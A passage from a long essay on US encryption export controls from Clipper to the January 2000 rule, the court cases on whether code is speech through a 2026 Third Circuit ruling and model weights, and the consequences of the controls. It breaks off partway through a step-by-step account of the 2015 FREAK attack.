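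In 1994 Blaze experimented with a related device that the NSA had let him take home. He found that a user could keep the strong encryption while leaving the police with a useless access field. The *New York Times* reported the flaw before he formally published it. Kehl and colleagues call this the final blow to Clipper. Jarvis and Martin doubt that it decided much, because officials pursued key escrow for three more years and none of the people they interviewed said Blaze's paper was the deciding reason it ended. The two views are compatible if one separates the chip from the policy. Clipper had no future after 1994, but the administration kept looking for a form of escrow that companies would accept.

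### From escrow to key recovery

In 1995 the administration proposed the next version, which needed no chip. It would ease the export of software with 64-bit keys, provided that private agents certified by the government held copies of the keys. Customers would get keys 24 bits longer than the usual limit, but they would have to trust an outside party with them.

Most companies held out, but in January 1996 Lotus made its own deal with the government to export its Notes software. Clinton Brooks of the NSA told Washington Technology (*Lotus Breaks Cryptography Coalition*, 1996) that the arrangement was Lotus's idea and that he hoped other companies would make similar offers. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel until 1994, thought the outcome depended on Lotus's customers, who might refuse the product because the government had been involved in it.

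That July the administration began to speak of "key recovery". It argued that companies would sometimes lose their keys and would want spare copies, which the police could also use with a court order. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, later told Jarvis and Martin that the administration had marketed key recovery as something everybody would want. A business has reason to keep spare keys to its stored files, but much less reason to keep the key to a telephone call that has ended. Recordings of such calls were a large part of what the police wanted.

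On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products after a single review if they promised to develop and sell products with key recovery. The permission ran for six months at a time, and a company could lose it by making no progress on its promise. After two years the limit would return to 40 bits for products without key recovery. Eleven companies, including IBM, Apple and RSA Data Security, formed an alliance to develop key recovery products, and it grew to more than fifty members.

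It is hard to tell how many of the alliance's members sincerely supported key recovery. James Bidzos of RSA Data Security joined, yet in September 1997 he wrote in the *New York Times* that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He told Jarvis and Martin that some members wanted to help and that others did not want to refuse the government outright. For the second group, joining was an easy way to get 56-bit licences.

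In November 1996 President Clinton ordered the transfer of export controls on non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued its rule on 30 December. Commerce put encryption in a special category instead of treating it as an ordinary civilian product, and most items still needed a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export licensing*, a reply to public comments on the rule, records complaints that decisions now took longer because Commerce's reviews involved the Energy Department and other agencies that had played no part in State's.

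Key recovery also needed the agreement of other governments. If American products came with a spare key for the police and Swiss products did not, foreign customers had a reason to buy Swiss. In 1997 the United States asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to endorse key recovery. France was in favour, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland were against, and the OECD's guidelines did not endorse it. In October the European Commission rejected key recovery outright, partly because people who feared surveillance might avoid online commerce.

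The technical case had weakened too. In May 1997 a group of cryptographers that included Diffie, Rivest and Blaze concluded that a recovery system on the scale the police wanted would be less secure and more expensive than ordinary encryption, and that nobody yet knew how to build one. James Dempsey, who worked for the organisation that convened the group, said the government could no longer simply ask people to trust its expertise after that.

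The administration relaxed the limits for one kind of customer at a time. In June 1997, according to O'Reilly's *Political Aspects of Cryptography*, it let Netscape and Microsoft sell 128-bit software to banks for financial transactions. In September 1998 it stopped requiring promises about key recovery and let companies sell 56-bit products, after one review, anywhere except seven states that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* specifies that companies needed neither new recovery plans nor renewals of old ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* says that insurance companies and the foreign subsidiaries of American firms could also get stronger products.

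### The Vienna talks of 1998

While the United States loosened its own export rules, it was also party to an agreement that tightened those of some other countries. Under this agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, member states coordinate their export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. Its Cold War predecessor, COCOM, had exempted all mass-market and public-domain software under a provision called the General Software Note. Digital Data Security, a company that sold an encryption toolkit, argued that this provision left COCOM members free to export such programs. The United States still restricted mass-market encryption, so an American company could face limits that a competitor in another member state did not.

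Negotiators took encryption out of the exemption at a meeting in Vienna on 2 and 3 December 1998. They added a new note that exempted mass-market encryption products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits. This was a new restriction for countries that had relied on the old exemption, though it was looser than the American limit of 56 bits. If the members had enforced it for long, it would have weakened the argument that foreign firms would supply whatever American firms could not.

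Two gaps limited the agreement's effect. According to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*, public-domain encryption stayed free for export, so the agreement did not cover programs that people gave away, and the negotiators did not settle whether sending software over the internet counted as an export. The 64-bit limit for mass-market products also lasted only two years, until the member states removed it at their meeting of 30 November to 1 December 2000.

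### The rule of January 2000

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would lift nearly all export restrictions on retail encryption, whatever the key length. The announcement surprised even many of the people who had campaigned for the change. The Bureau of Export Administration set out the details in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a rule that took effect on 14 January.

Companies could now export encryption with keys of any length to individuals, businesses and other non-government customers. They first had to submit the product for a technical review, but they could start shipping 30 days after filing a complete request unless officials told them otherwise. Retail products, those that were widely available and needed little support from the seller, could also go to foreign governments. Other products sold to governments still required a licence, as did services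 an internet provider ran specifically for a government, such as a private network for one of its agencies. Exporters also had to report some sales.

The rule treated public source code more generously than finished products. If the author charged no fee or royalty for commercial products made from the code, anyone could export it without a review. The exporter only had to email the bureau a copy of the code or its internet address by the time of export. Under such a rule, Zimmermann's friends would have needed only to send that email to release PGP lawfully. Posting the code where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it to a barred country.

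The bureau also relaxed its treatment of deemed exports. American companies did not need a review to share encryption technology with foreign staff of their subsidiaries who were working in the United States. The ban on exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria remained, as did embargoes on Serbia and the Taliban-controlled parts of Afghanistan.

Nine months later, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*, a final rule under the same title, removed the 30-day wait and the separate treatment of government customers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia. A special exception for products that offered key recovery remained in the regulations after that, until the renamed export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security, deleted it as obsolete.

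The government gave up limits on key length for most buyers, but it kept inspecting products and controlling sales to foreign governments. The claim that the controls ended in 2000 is therefore true only for ordinary customers.

### Why the government gave way

According to the National Research Council, senior intelligence officials accepted that their ability to intercept communications would decline in the long run, so the controls were meant only to delay that decline. The government also valued licensing because a company that wanted to export had to show officials how its product worked.

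Officials did not expect to stop determined individuals. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA knew criminals, terrorists and Zimmermann could write their own encryption, but thought amateurs and small firms would make mistakes it could exploit. He said that if somebody had guaranteed that no company earning over $10 million a year would ever write an encryption program, the agency "would have taken that deal". He was speaking almost thirty years later and had a record to defend, but his account fits the policy, which put the most pressure on large companies.

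Foreign competition threatened this strategy more than free software did. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES, so a careful buyer abroad could already get 56-bit encryption without an American product. But the association described only 15 as mass-market programs. The count was good evidence that the controls could not keep DES from a foreign bank, but much weaker evidence that ordinary computer users had a foreign substitute for what Microsoft might have sold them. It also came from an interested party and did not measure sales.

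Researchers at George Washington University produced a stronger survey in June 1999. They found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries. They judged the products to be as good as American ones on average, so quality was no longer an obvious reason for foreign buyers to wait for an American export licence. The two surveys cannot be compared to measure growth, because the earlier one counted products and this one counted companies, including distributors.

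The estimates of lost sales were rougher. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years, a figure that depended on estimating what companies would have sold without them. Baker complained that nobody examined the industry's claims closely, but he recognized that the NSA could not win the argument: "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies". He also suggested that companies might have sold escrowed products abroad by leaving the keys with each customer's own government.

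Even so, the claims worked. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from government, industry and the campaign groups in early 2021, and most of those who ranked the causes put industry's fear of losing foreign markets first. McConnell called industry the biggest factor. He said that by late 1997 the general feeling in government was that it was too late to contain encryption and there was little point in holding back American companies. Bidzos recalled President Clinton telling him at a fundraiser that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI were all urging caution.

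These interviews explain the end of key escrow better than they explain the events of 1999. The study dates the policy's end to late 1997, almost two years before the White House lifted the limits on key length, and some things changed in between.

One of them was Congress. Representative Maria Cantwell's 1993 bill to relax the controls was included in the main export legislation, but according to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, the House Intelligence Committee deleted it after heavy lobbying by the NSA. None of the later bills passed either, but the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which Representative Bob Goodlatte first introduced in 1996, eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House. The administration could no longer count on Congress to leave the rules alone, and by acting first it could keep the reviews and the licences for government customers.

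Online commerce also needed stronger encryption than the 56-bit limit allowed. In 1998 a committee advising the president reported that business customers treated encryption as an item on a checklist and would not buy software without it. In August 1999, less than a year after the concession of September 1998, the same committee recommended raising the limit for mass-market products to 128 bits, by then the standard for online commerce.

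The National Research Council's 1996 report probably mattered because of who wrote it. Marc Rotenberg, who ran a privacy group in Washington, thought it was very influential because people there regarded it as independent. The committee opposed any ban on encryption inside the country but wanted export controls "progressively relaxed but not eliminated", which is close to what the government eventually did. The effect of court rulings on source code is less clear. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, considered them the main reason that key escrow ended. But McConnell, who was closer to the decision, said that the policy papers he sent to the president and senior officials never mentioned the cases as relevant.

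William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, remembered an argument that appealed to the security agencies themselves: if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better that they buy an American product than an Israeli, Russian or French one that the government knew nothing about. By 1999, then, strict limits on key length were hindering the controls' other purpose, which was to let officials see how the products worked. Officials kept that ability through the technical review in the January 2000 rule.

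## Whether code is speech: rulings from 1996 to 2026

The White House lifted most of the encryption controls, but many technologists credit the courts. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the government over the controls in 1995. The EFF, which represented him, has called his lawsuit a landmark that established code as speech and changed the export rules. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) says that the slogan "code is speech" has played a key role in Silicon Valley's libertarian self-image.

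Several judges decided that source code can be speech, but no court order ended the encryption controls. One appeals court found that a program was speech and still upheld a ban on distributing it. These rulings were narrower than the slogan "code is speech", which, taken literally, would legally bar American officials from restricting software even where they had the practical means to do so.

### Prior restraint and the function of code

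American federal cases start in a district court. The loser can appeal to a regional court of appeals, called a circuit. Most circuits are numbered, and the Ninth Circuit, for example, covers California. A circuit's rulings bind only the courts in its region. The Supreme Court can settle disagreements between circuits, but it chooses which cases to hear.

The First Amendment to the Constitution protects freedom of speech. Judges first ask whether an activity counts as speech, a question lawyers call coverage. If it does, the government may still restrict it but must justify doing so, and the strength of the justification required depends largely on the government's reason. A rule aimed at particular ideas faces strict scrutiny, meaning it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule with some other aim faces intermediate scrutiny, meaning it must serve an important interest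 and restrict no more speech than it needs to. The Supreme Court set out this second test in 1968, when it upheld the conviction of David O'Brien, who had burned his draft card in protest. The government could forbid the burning because its reason had nothing to do with his opinions.

Software is hard to fit into this scheme because the same text can inform a reader and operate a machine. The line `pow(4, 3, 22)` from the toy example of RSA shows anyone who knows Python how Bob encrypts his message, and a computer can run the same line to encrypt it. An official who banned the line because it taught people about RSA would be regulating its content, while one who banned it because computers could encrypt with it would be regulating its function, even though that ban would also stop the teaching.

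Prior restraint was also central to Bernstein's case. It means stopping speech before publication, usually by requiring a licence, instead of punishing the speaker afterwards. Courts distrust it because people who need permission tend to censor themselves, and because officials can refuse permission out of dislike for the speaker and conceal that motive. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court therefore set conditions for such licensing. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, the applicant must have quick access to a court, and the censor, not the applicant, must go to court and prove the case.

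### Karn's disk

The State Department allowed the export of a book containing source code, but later classed Phil Karn's disk of the same code as a munition. Karn sued in September 1995, and six months later Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Congress had barred courts from reviewing what officials put on the munitions list, so Richey considered only the constitutional claims.

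Karn argued that the disk was "pure speech" and that the control should face strict scrutiny. People could read the code on a screen, and it included comments that a computer ignores. Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment covered the disk, but held that the test depended on the government's reason for the control, not the form of the speech. The government wanted to keep foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages and did not object to any idea on the disk. Richey therefore applied the O'Brien test, and the control passed.

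Karn also said the control was pointless because people abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to second-guess the president on foreign policy. He added that Karn could not seriously deny that, without the controls, foreign targets would have more encryption products to choose from.

Richey upheld the different treatment of the book and the disk for a similar reason. Karn had conceded that using the code from the book took more time and effort than using the disk, and Richey thought this made the distinction rational. In effect, he accepted delay as enough to justify a control. Under his reasoning, a rule can be lawful even if determined people can get around it.

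Richey's ruling did not settle the question for other courts. The Commerce Department took over control of encryption exports while Karn's appeal was pending, and in 1997 the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Richey had been right.

### Bernstein's four pages

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He built it from a one-way hash function, the kind of calculation PGP uses to make message digests. In a much simplified version, two people who share a secret key feed it into the hash function and get a series of numbers that nobody else can predict. If the first number is 7 and the first letter of the message is number 4 in the alphabet, the sender transmits 11. The recipient computes the same 7 and subtracts it to get 4.

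The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, since a programmer could easily turn one into the other, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove it. He described the method in an academic paper, in less than four printed pages of source code, and in English instructions that followed the code line by line. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. After he sued, it dropped its claim that the paper needed one.

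Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she became the first judge to treat source code as speech under the First Amendment. That December, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The government had just transferred the controls to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 she struck down the Commerce rules too, partly because they denied encryption software the exceptions available to other software, for instance when it was publicly available or foreigners already had it. She ordered the department to stop enforcing the rules, but the order was on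 hold while the government appealed.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision two to one, on somewhat narrower grounds. Writing for the majority, Judge Betty Fletcher relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to explain methods precisely and let colleagues test them, much as mathematicians use equations. The government hardly disputed this but argued that it was regulating only the code's function. The NSA had recommended controlling encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does".

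Fletcher answered that source code is meant for people to read, and that a computer can use only the translated form, called object code. More importantly, she rejected the idea that speech loses its protection if it has any practical function. She wrote that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech.

The licensing system did not meet the *Freedman* conditions. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which put almost no limit on their discretion. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

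Most of these defects were procedural, and Congress could have fixed them with firm deadlines, clear criteria and judicial review. The majority did not say whether a better licensing law would have been constitutional, and it did not address object code. Snuffle's code was also easy to call an explanation, because Bernstein had left out the hash function and the program could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

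Judge Myron Bright joined the majority but wrote separately that source code also serves to control computers and "in that regard does not command protection". The dissenter, Judge Thomas Nelson, regarded encryption source code as a building tool, even though academics sometimes discuss it.

The decision lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announced that it would lift most of the controls, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the decision in *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999) so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but they never did. Rozenshtein says that the government settled with Bernstein and let him post his work. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, reviewed the encryption cases in a 2026 opinion and says instead that the rehearing was withdrawn as moot, meaning that no live dispute was left. The court's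 version fits the rule of January 2000, which let anyone publish free source code after emailing the government. Either way, the best-known ruling for the idea that code is speech has had no legal force since 1999, although other judges still cite its reasoning.

### Junger, Corley and the limits of the slogan

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the court ruled in his favour and went further than the panel in Bernstein's case, which had looked at how cryptographers used source code. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general because programmers can use it to exchange ideas. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

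Junger's victory was incomplete. The judges said the code's function would matter when a court applied intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back for that review without deciding whether the export rules, which the government had by then relaxed, were constitutional.

The Second Circuit did take that step a year later, in a copyright case, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, in both source and object code. The federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbade distributing such tools. The judges distinguished three kinds of communication through a program. Instructions from a programmer to a computer are never speech. A program's messages to its user may be speech. Code that one programmer can read to learn something from another is speech, even as object code.

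On that basis, the judges held that the First Amendment covered Corley's program, but they upheld the order against distributing it. The law applied to the program because it could make a computer decrypt a DVD, and the judges held that this capability was not speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny, and the law passed.

*Corley* is the clearest evidence that the slogan "code is speech" overstates the protection code receives. Appeals courts both held that code was speech and ruled on the restriction in only two of the four encryption and DVD cases. The panel in Bernstein's case struck the restriction down, but the Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling. In *Corley*, the court upheld the restriction, and its ruling still stands. Rozenshtein therefore reads Bernstein's case as showing only that being code does not prevent something from being speech. Whether the government is regulating the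 code's expressive side is a separate question.

The law professor Orin Kerr had raised a deeper objection soon after *Junger*. He pointed out that anything can convey information about itself. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to let someone take it apart, and robbing a bank can teach others how to do it. If that were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover nearly all conduct.

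Kerr's objection is strong against the broad rule in *Junger* but much weaker against Fletcher's opinion. She had evidence that cryptographers regularly discuss research by reading one another's code, and people do not normally rob banks to share ideas.

### Gun files and the 2026 ruling

The next important appeal concerned files for printing guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes designs for firearms, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people can make on a 3D printer. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) says that people downloaded its files millions of times after the company published them online in 2012–2013 and briefly in 2018.

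In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing its gun files for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and, for several months, mailed them to customers on USB drives instead. That November New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state who was not a licensed gun manufacturer digital instructions that could program a 3D printer to make a gun. According to the company's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), which reprints the appeals court's account of the facts, it has screened visitors since 2020 and refused the files to people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence and to anyone outside the United States. New Jersey could not recall copies that had already been downloaded, but one small state's law changed how a hostile publisher distributed its files.

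The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued. The case moved between Texas and New Jersey for years while courts argued over which state should hear it. On 12 February 2026, all three judges on the Third Circuit panel agreed to dismiss it.

They accepted that the First Amendment can cover code but held that nobody may assume it does. A person who challenges a restriction must show that the use of the code that the law burdens actually expresses or communicates ideas. Judge Cheryl Krause listed what a court should examine:

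- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people or machines use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

She rejected the analogy with a musical score, because playing music is always expressive and a score cannot make a machine do anything on its own. She instead compared gun code to air navigation charts, which earlier courts had treated as products, like a compass, because pilots rely on them as tools, whereas a guide to mushrooms was a work of ideas. Without a line between tools and works of ideas, she suggested, the slogan would cast doubt on laws against distributing computer viruses and ransomware.

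The judges did not decide whether the gun files were speech. They said they could not tell from the complaint, which listed file formats and claimed that every file had scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The company had declined the lower court's invitation to explain in more detail. The ruling therefore depended partly on how the complaint was written, and a better one might succeed.

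Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that technology companies now had a better chance of First Amendment protection, while the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) called the test a new obstacle. The second reading describes the practical effect better. Under *Junger*, source code is protected from the start and the government must justify its rule, whereas the new test first requires the publisher to prove that the code is expressive.

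Defense Distributed objects to this order of steps. It argues in its petition that the function of speech may justify restricting it, but not denying that it is speech. It points out that the Supreme Court treats even threats and incitement as speech before asking whether the state may punish them. It also warns that people with unfamiliar technology would need something like an expert report just to start a lawsuit. It says its files do nothing by themselves, because making a gun also takes other software, a machine and human judgement.

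Josh Blackman, one of the company's lawyers, had argued more broadly in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020) that the First Amendment protects data as such. He relied on a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court said that creating and spreading information is speech. The Third Circuit answered that this remark was not part of what the Supreme Court had decided.

The petition is right that the new test conflicts with *Junger*, as the judges acknowledged. Its claim that every other appeals court agrees with *Junger* is weaker. The Second Circuit excluded instructions to computers altogether, and in a 2022 District of Columbia case that the petition also cites, nobody disputed that the code was speech. Two weeks after the ruling, a federal judge in Florida used the new test to refuse temporary protection to another publisher of gun files.

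On 10 August 2026, the company asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response on 24 September, which suggests the justices did not consider the petition obviously hopeless. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. The docket in the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) lists no decision after that.

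### Model weights

The dispute now extends to AI. In 2024 the federal government asked for comments on models whose weights anyone can download. A group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla cited the source code cases and warned that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment.

Rozenshtein thinks those cases support the opposite conclusion. Programmers write source code to be read, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and even an expert cannot tell what the model does by reading them. Their main use is to make a computer produce an answer, and in this respect they resemble object code more than source code.

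One reply is that weights are scientific data, which can also be hard to read, as the raw output of a DNA sequencer is. Rozenshtein answers that people use weights mainly to run models and only rarely as a description of the world. He allows two exceptions. Someone might release weights to protest AI regulation, in which case intermediate scrutiny would apply. A restriction might also prevent people from using a model, which he thinks they may have a right to do even if nobody has a right to publish its weights. But most people use AI through a company's servers and never need the weights.

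His view is a middle position. Research papers and the readable algorithms behind a model would keep their protection, while the trained weights would usually have none. A developer could lawfully explain how to build a dangerous model and still have no right to distribute the model itself.

The lawyer Michel Paradis almost reverses this division in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that algorithms are instructions, which courts usually allow the government to restrict under the O'Brien test. In his view, the weights of a language model are different because they encode a huge collection of human speech, and people made editorial choices about what to include. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In 2024 the Supreme Court said in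 *Moody v. NetChoice* that presenting a curated selection of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the sorting. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. He does not extend the argument to models of protein folding or board games.

Paradis also answers the objection that weights are unreadable numbers. Nobody can read the pits on a CD-ROM or the pulses in an optical fibre, he argues, yet both carry protected speech. This is a good reply to the claim that only readable material counts, but the comparison is incomplete. A player turns the pits on a disc back into the song the musician recorded, whereas a language model generally does not return the texts it was trained on and can produce contradictory statements that none of its makers chose. Paradis concedes that weights are much further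 removed from their sources than a compressed file is, but he sees nothing in existing law that makes this decisive.

His argument from curation is strongest against a law about content, such as one requiring models to express approved political views. It is weaker against a limit on the compute used for training, which would apply equally to the Fox News model and the MSNBC model. Karn argued similarly in 1996 that his disk was pure speech, and Richey replied that the reason for a rule determines which test a court applies. A court that followed Richey would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a control meant to stop cyberattacks, even if it agreed that the weights were speech.

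The five factors from the gun case would tend to favour Rozenshtein when a company simply releases weights for other people's computers to run. A researcher who shared a small model's weights so that colleagues could study how it works internally would have a better claim, because one specialist would be communicating with another. Rozenshtein and two co-authors, whom Paradis quotes, wrote that leading experts needed months to begin to understand a medium-sized model. They meant this as proof that weights are unreadable, but it also shows that some people obtain weights to learn from them.

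In 2026, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The EFF responded by applying its old slogan to AI, in a statement with a section headed "Decades Later, Code Is Still Speech". It argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. It complained that other models with similar abilities faced only voluntary testing, and said that controls invite abuse when officials impose them without clear and fair standards. It accepted that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might justify limited regulation.

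Bernstein's case gives some support to the complaint about standards, since Fletcher objected to the same kind of unchecked discretion. But Bernstein wanted to publish four pages of his own writing, whereas the controls on Anthropic restricted who could use a product. The EFF also argues that freedom of expression requires access to such tools. That argument is closer to the users' right Rozenshtein mentions than to anything the courts decided about source code.

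The EFF makes a separate, more conventional argument about earlier sanctions on Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, which the EFF says was punishment for publicly refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This argument does not depend on whether code or weights are speech, because a company's public statements plainly are. A court temporarily blocked the sanctions.

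### What no court has decided

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether computer code is speech, and none of the encryption cases produced a lasting appellate decision on whether the government may require a licence to export source code. The appeals judges in *Junger* did not review the more lenient rules of 2000, leaving that to the lower court.

None of these cases involved model weights. If a publisher challenged a ban on publishing them, the court would first have to decide whether the First Amendment covers weights, and the answer might depend on where the publisher sued. *Junger* would help the publisher only if the judges extended it from readable source code to unreadable numbers. In New Jersey or Pennsylvania, the publisher would have to show what the weights communicated and to whom.

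If the court found that the First Amendment covered them, it would still have to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. A licensing system could also be challenged as a prior restraint. Officials could reduce that risk by adding the deadlines, clear criteria and access to the courts that the encryption rules lacked, but Bernstein's case ended before any court decided whether such changes would have been enough.

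A halt to AGI might not involve publication. Karn, Bernstein, Junger and Corley all wanted to distribute existing code, but a limit on training would stop a developer from running a computation. Paradis would treat such a limit on a language model as a restriction on the speech that goes into it. The government would reply that it was regulating the use of powerful machines, as it regulates other dangerous industrial activity. The rulings on source code do not settle this dispute.

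## What the encryption controls prevented and what they cost

Officials could use the export controls to stop determined users from getting strong encryption, to keep it out of mass-market products, to keep reading foreign messages, or to gain time. The controls did almost nothing to stop determined users, but they had a much larger effect on ordinary web traffic, most of which still had only weak encryption in the late 1990s. People who say the controls failed usually have PGP in mind, a free program that the government could not keep from spreading.

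### Determined users

From late 1992, anyone abroad who badly wanted strong encryption could use PGP. Douglas Miller, who handled government affairs for the Software Publishers Association, told Jarvis and Martin that it was too late to contain strong encryption, so the rules had no national security benefit. His conclusion holds only if the rules were aimed at people who would seek out PGP. Bruce McConnell of the White House's encryption committee remembered PGP as "background noise" and thought the real threat to intelligence came from commercial products.

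Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, recalled that officials counted on amateurs to make mistakes. James Bidzos of RSA Data Security also said he knew that some people in government were content to let hobbyists carry on for that reason. Neither man named a program that the agency had broken because of such mistakes, so it is hard to tell whether the officials' confidence was justified. The controls did not stop determined users, but this mattered less to the officials who ran them than to their critics.

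### Weak browsers

The controls' effect on mass-market products is clearest in web browsers. Browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called SSL, or TLS in its later versions, and web addresses that use it start with "https". When a connection opens, the browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the website's server picks one. To comply with the export rules, engineers added "export" methods with short keys, including RSA keys of at most 512 bits. An American shop whose server supported strong encryption still had to use one of these methods if the customer's browser offered nothing better.

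Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over the controls, writes in *The sins of the 90s* (2024), on the cr.yp.to blog, that 95 percent of SSL connections in the late 1990s were limited to 512-bit RSA. Americans could legally use keys of any length within the United States, but they made up a large share of web users, so many of those weak connections were probably theirs. Jarvis and Martin note that manufacturers often made only the weak version of a product, even for the US market.

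Bruce Schneier's claim that export law kept encryption out of Windows for over a decade fits this pattern but is probably too strong. The main limits ended in January 2000, so a delay that long must have started before 1990, when few Windows users had a network connection to protect. From 1992, Microsoft could also export 40-bit encryption fairly easily. A safer claim is that the law kept strong encryption out of mass-market software during the few years when many people had begun to need it.

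### Law, patents and slow computers

Patents were an obstacle as well as export law. Bernstein notes that the patent on Diffie and Hellman's method was due to expire in 1997 and the one on RSA in 2000. Because the RSA patent and most of the export limits ended in the same year, their effects cannot be separated by dates alone. But the two obstacles affected different people. A large company could buy a patent licence, and Microsoft had a partnership with RSA Data Security from 1991, while Zimmermann, a lone author, had failed to get a free licence.

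PGP was also hard to use. Mitch Kapor, a co-founder of the EFF, told Jarvis and Martin that it was "impossibly difficult", and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, agreed. This helps explain why few people encrypted their email, but not why browsers had weak encryption, because a browser encrypts without any effort from the user.

Comparing an export browser with a full-strength one roughly isolates the law's effect. Both used RSA, so the patent was the same obstacle for both, and both were equally easy to use. Computing speed was no reason to shorten the session key, since the cipher RC4 runs about as fast with 128 bits as with 40, but it did matter for the public key. Doubling the length of an RSA number makes each multiplication about four times as much work and requires twice as many multiplications, so the server's private-key step takes about eight times as long.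 Operators of busy websites therefore had a reason besides the law to prefer 512-bit numbers, but almost nothing except the law explains the 40-bit session keys.

On this reasoning, the law delayed strong encryption in browsers by around five years, from the start of online shopping in the mid-1990s to the January 2000 rule. People then needed time to replace their old software.

The law explains much less about why so much traffic had no encryption at all. The cr.yp.to blog cites reports from 2010 that connections to Facebook were not encrypted, although the site already had half a billion users and companies had been free to use long keys for ten years. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. Meredith Whittaker (2024), in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, credits the leak with speeding up the adoption of encryption. Technology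 companies wanted to regain their customers' trust, so they encrypted more web traffic and added strong encryption to iPhones and Android phones.

Even then the change was incomplete. Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, describes a Nebraska case that began in 2022, in which Facebook's owner, Meta, gave police a mother's unencrypted messages with her daughter about an abortion. The messages helped send the mother to prison. Encryption by default spread slowly after 2000 mainly because companies had little reason to hurry. Export law contributed little to the delay.

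### FREAK and Logjam

Many programs kept the weakened export encryption long after the law stopped requiring it, so that old browsers would still work. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force modern browsers to use this weaker encryption.

In March they announced an attack called FREAK. The CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) describes the flaw behind it, which was that some programs accepted short RSA keys they had not asked for. An attack worked like this:

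1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption. An attacker who controls part of the route, such as a café's wireless network, changes the request to one for export RSA.
2. The server still supports export RSA, so it replies with a temporary 512-bit public key and signs it with its proper key.
3. The browser should refuse the key. Because of a bug, it accepts it and uses it to encrypt the secret from which both sides will compute the session key.
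4. The attacker splits the 512-bit number into its two primes, just as an eavesdropper could split 22 into 2 and 11 in the toy example of RSA. This gives the private key, which opens the secret and then the rest of the traffic.

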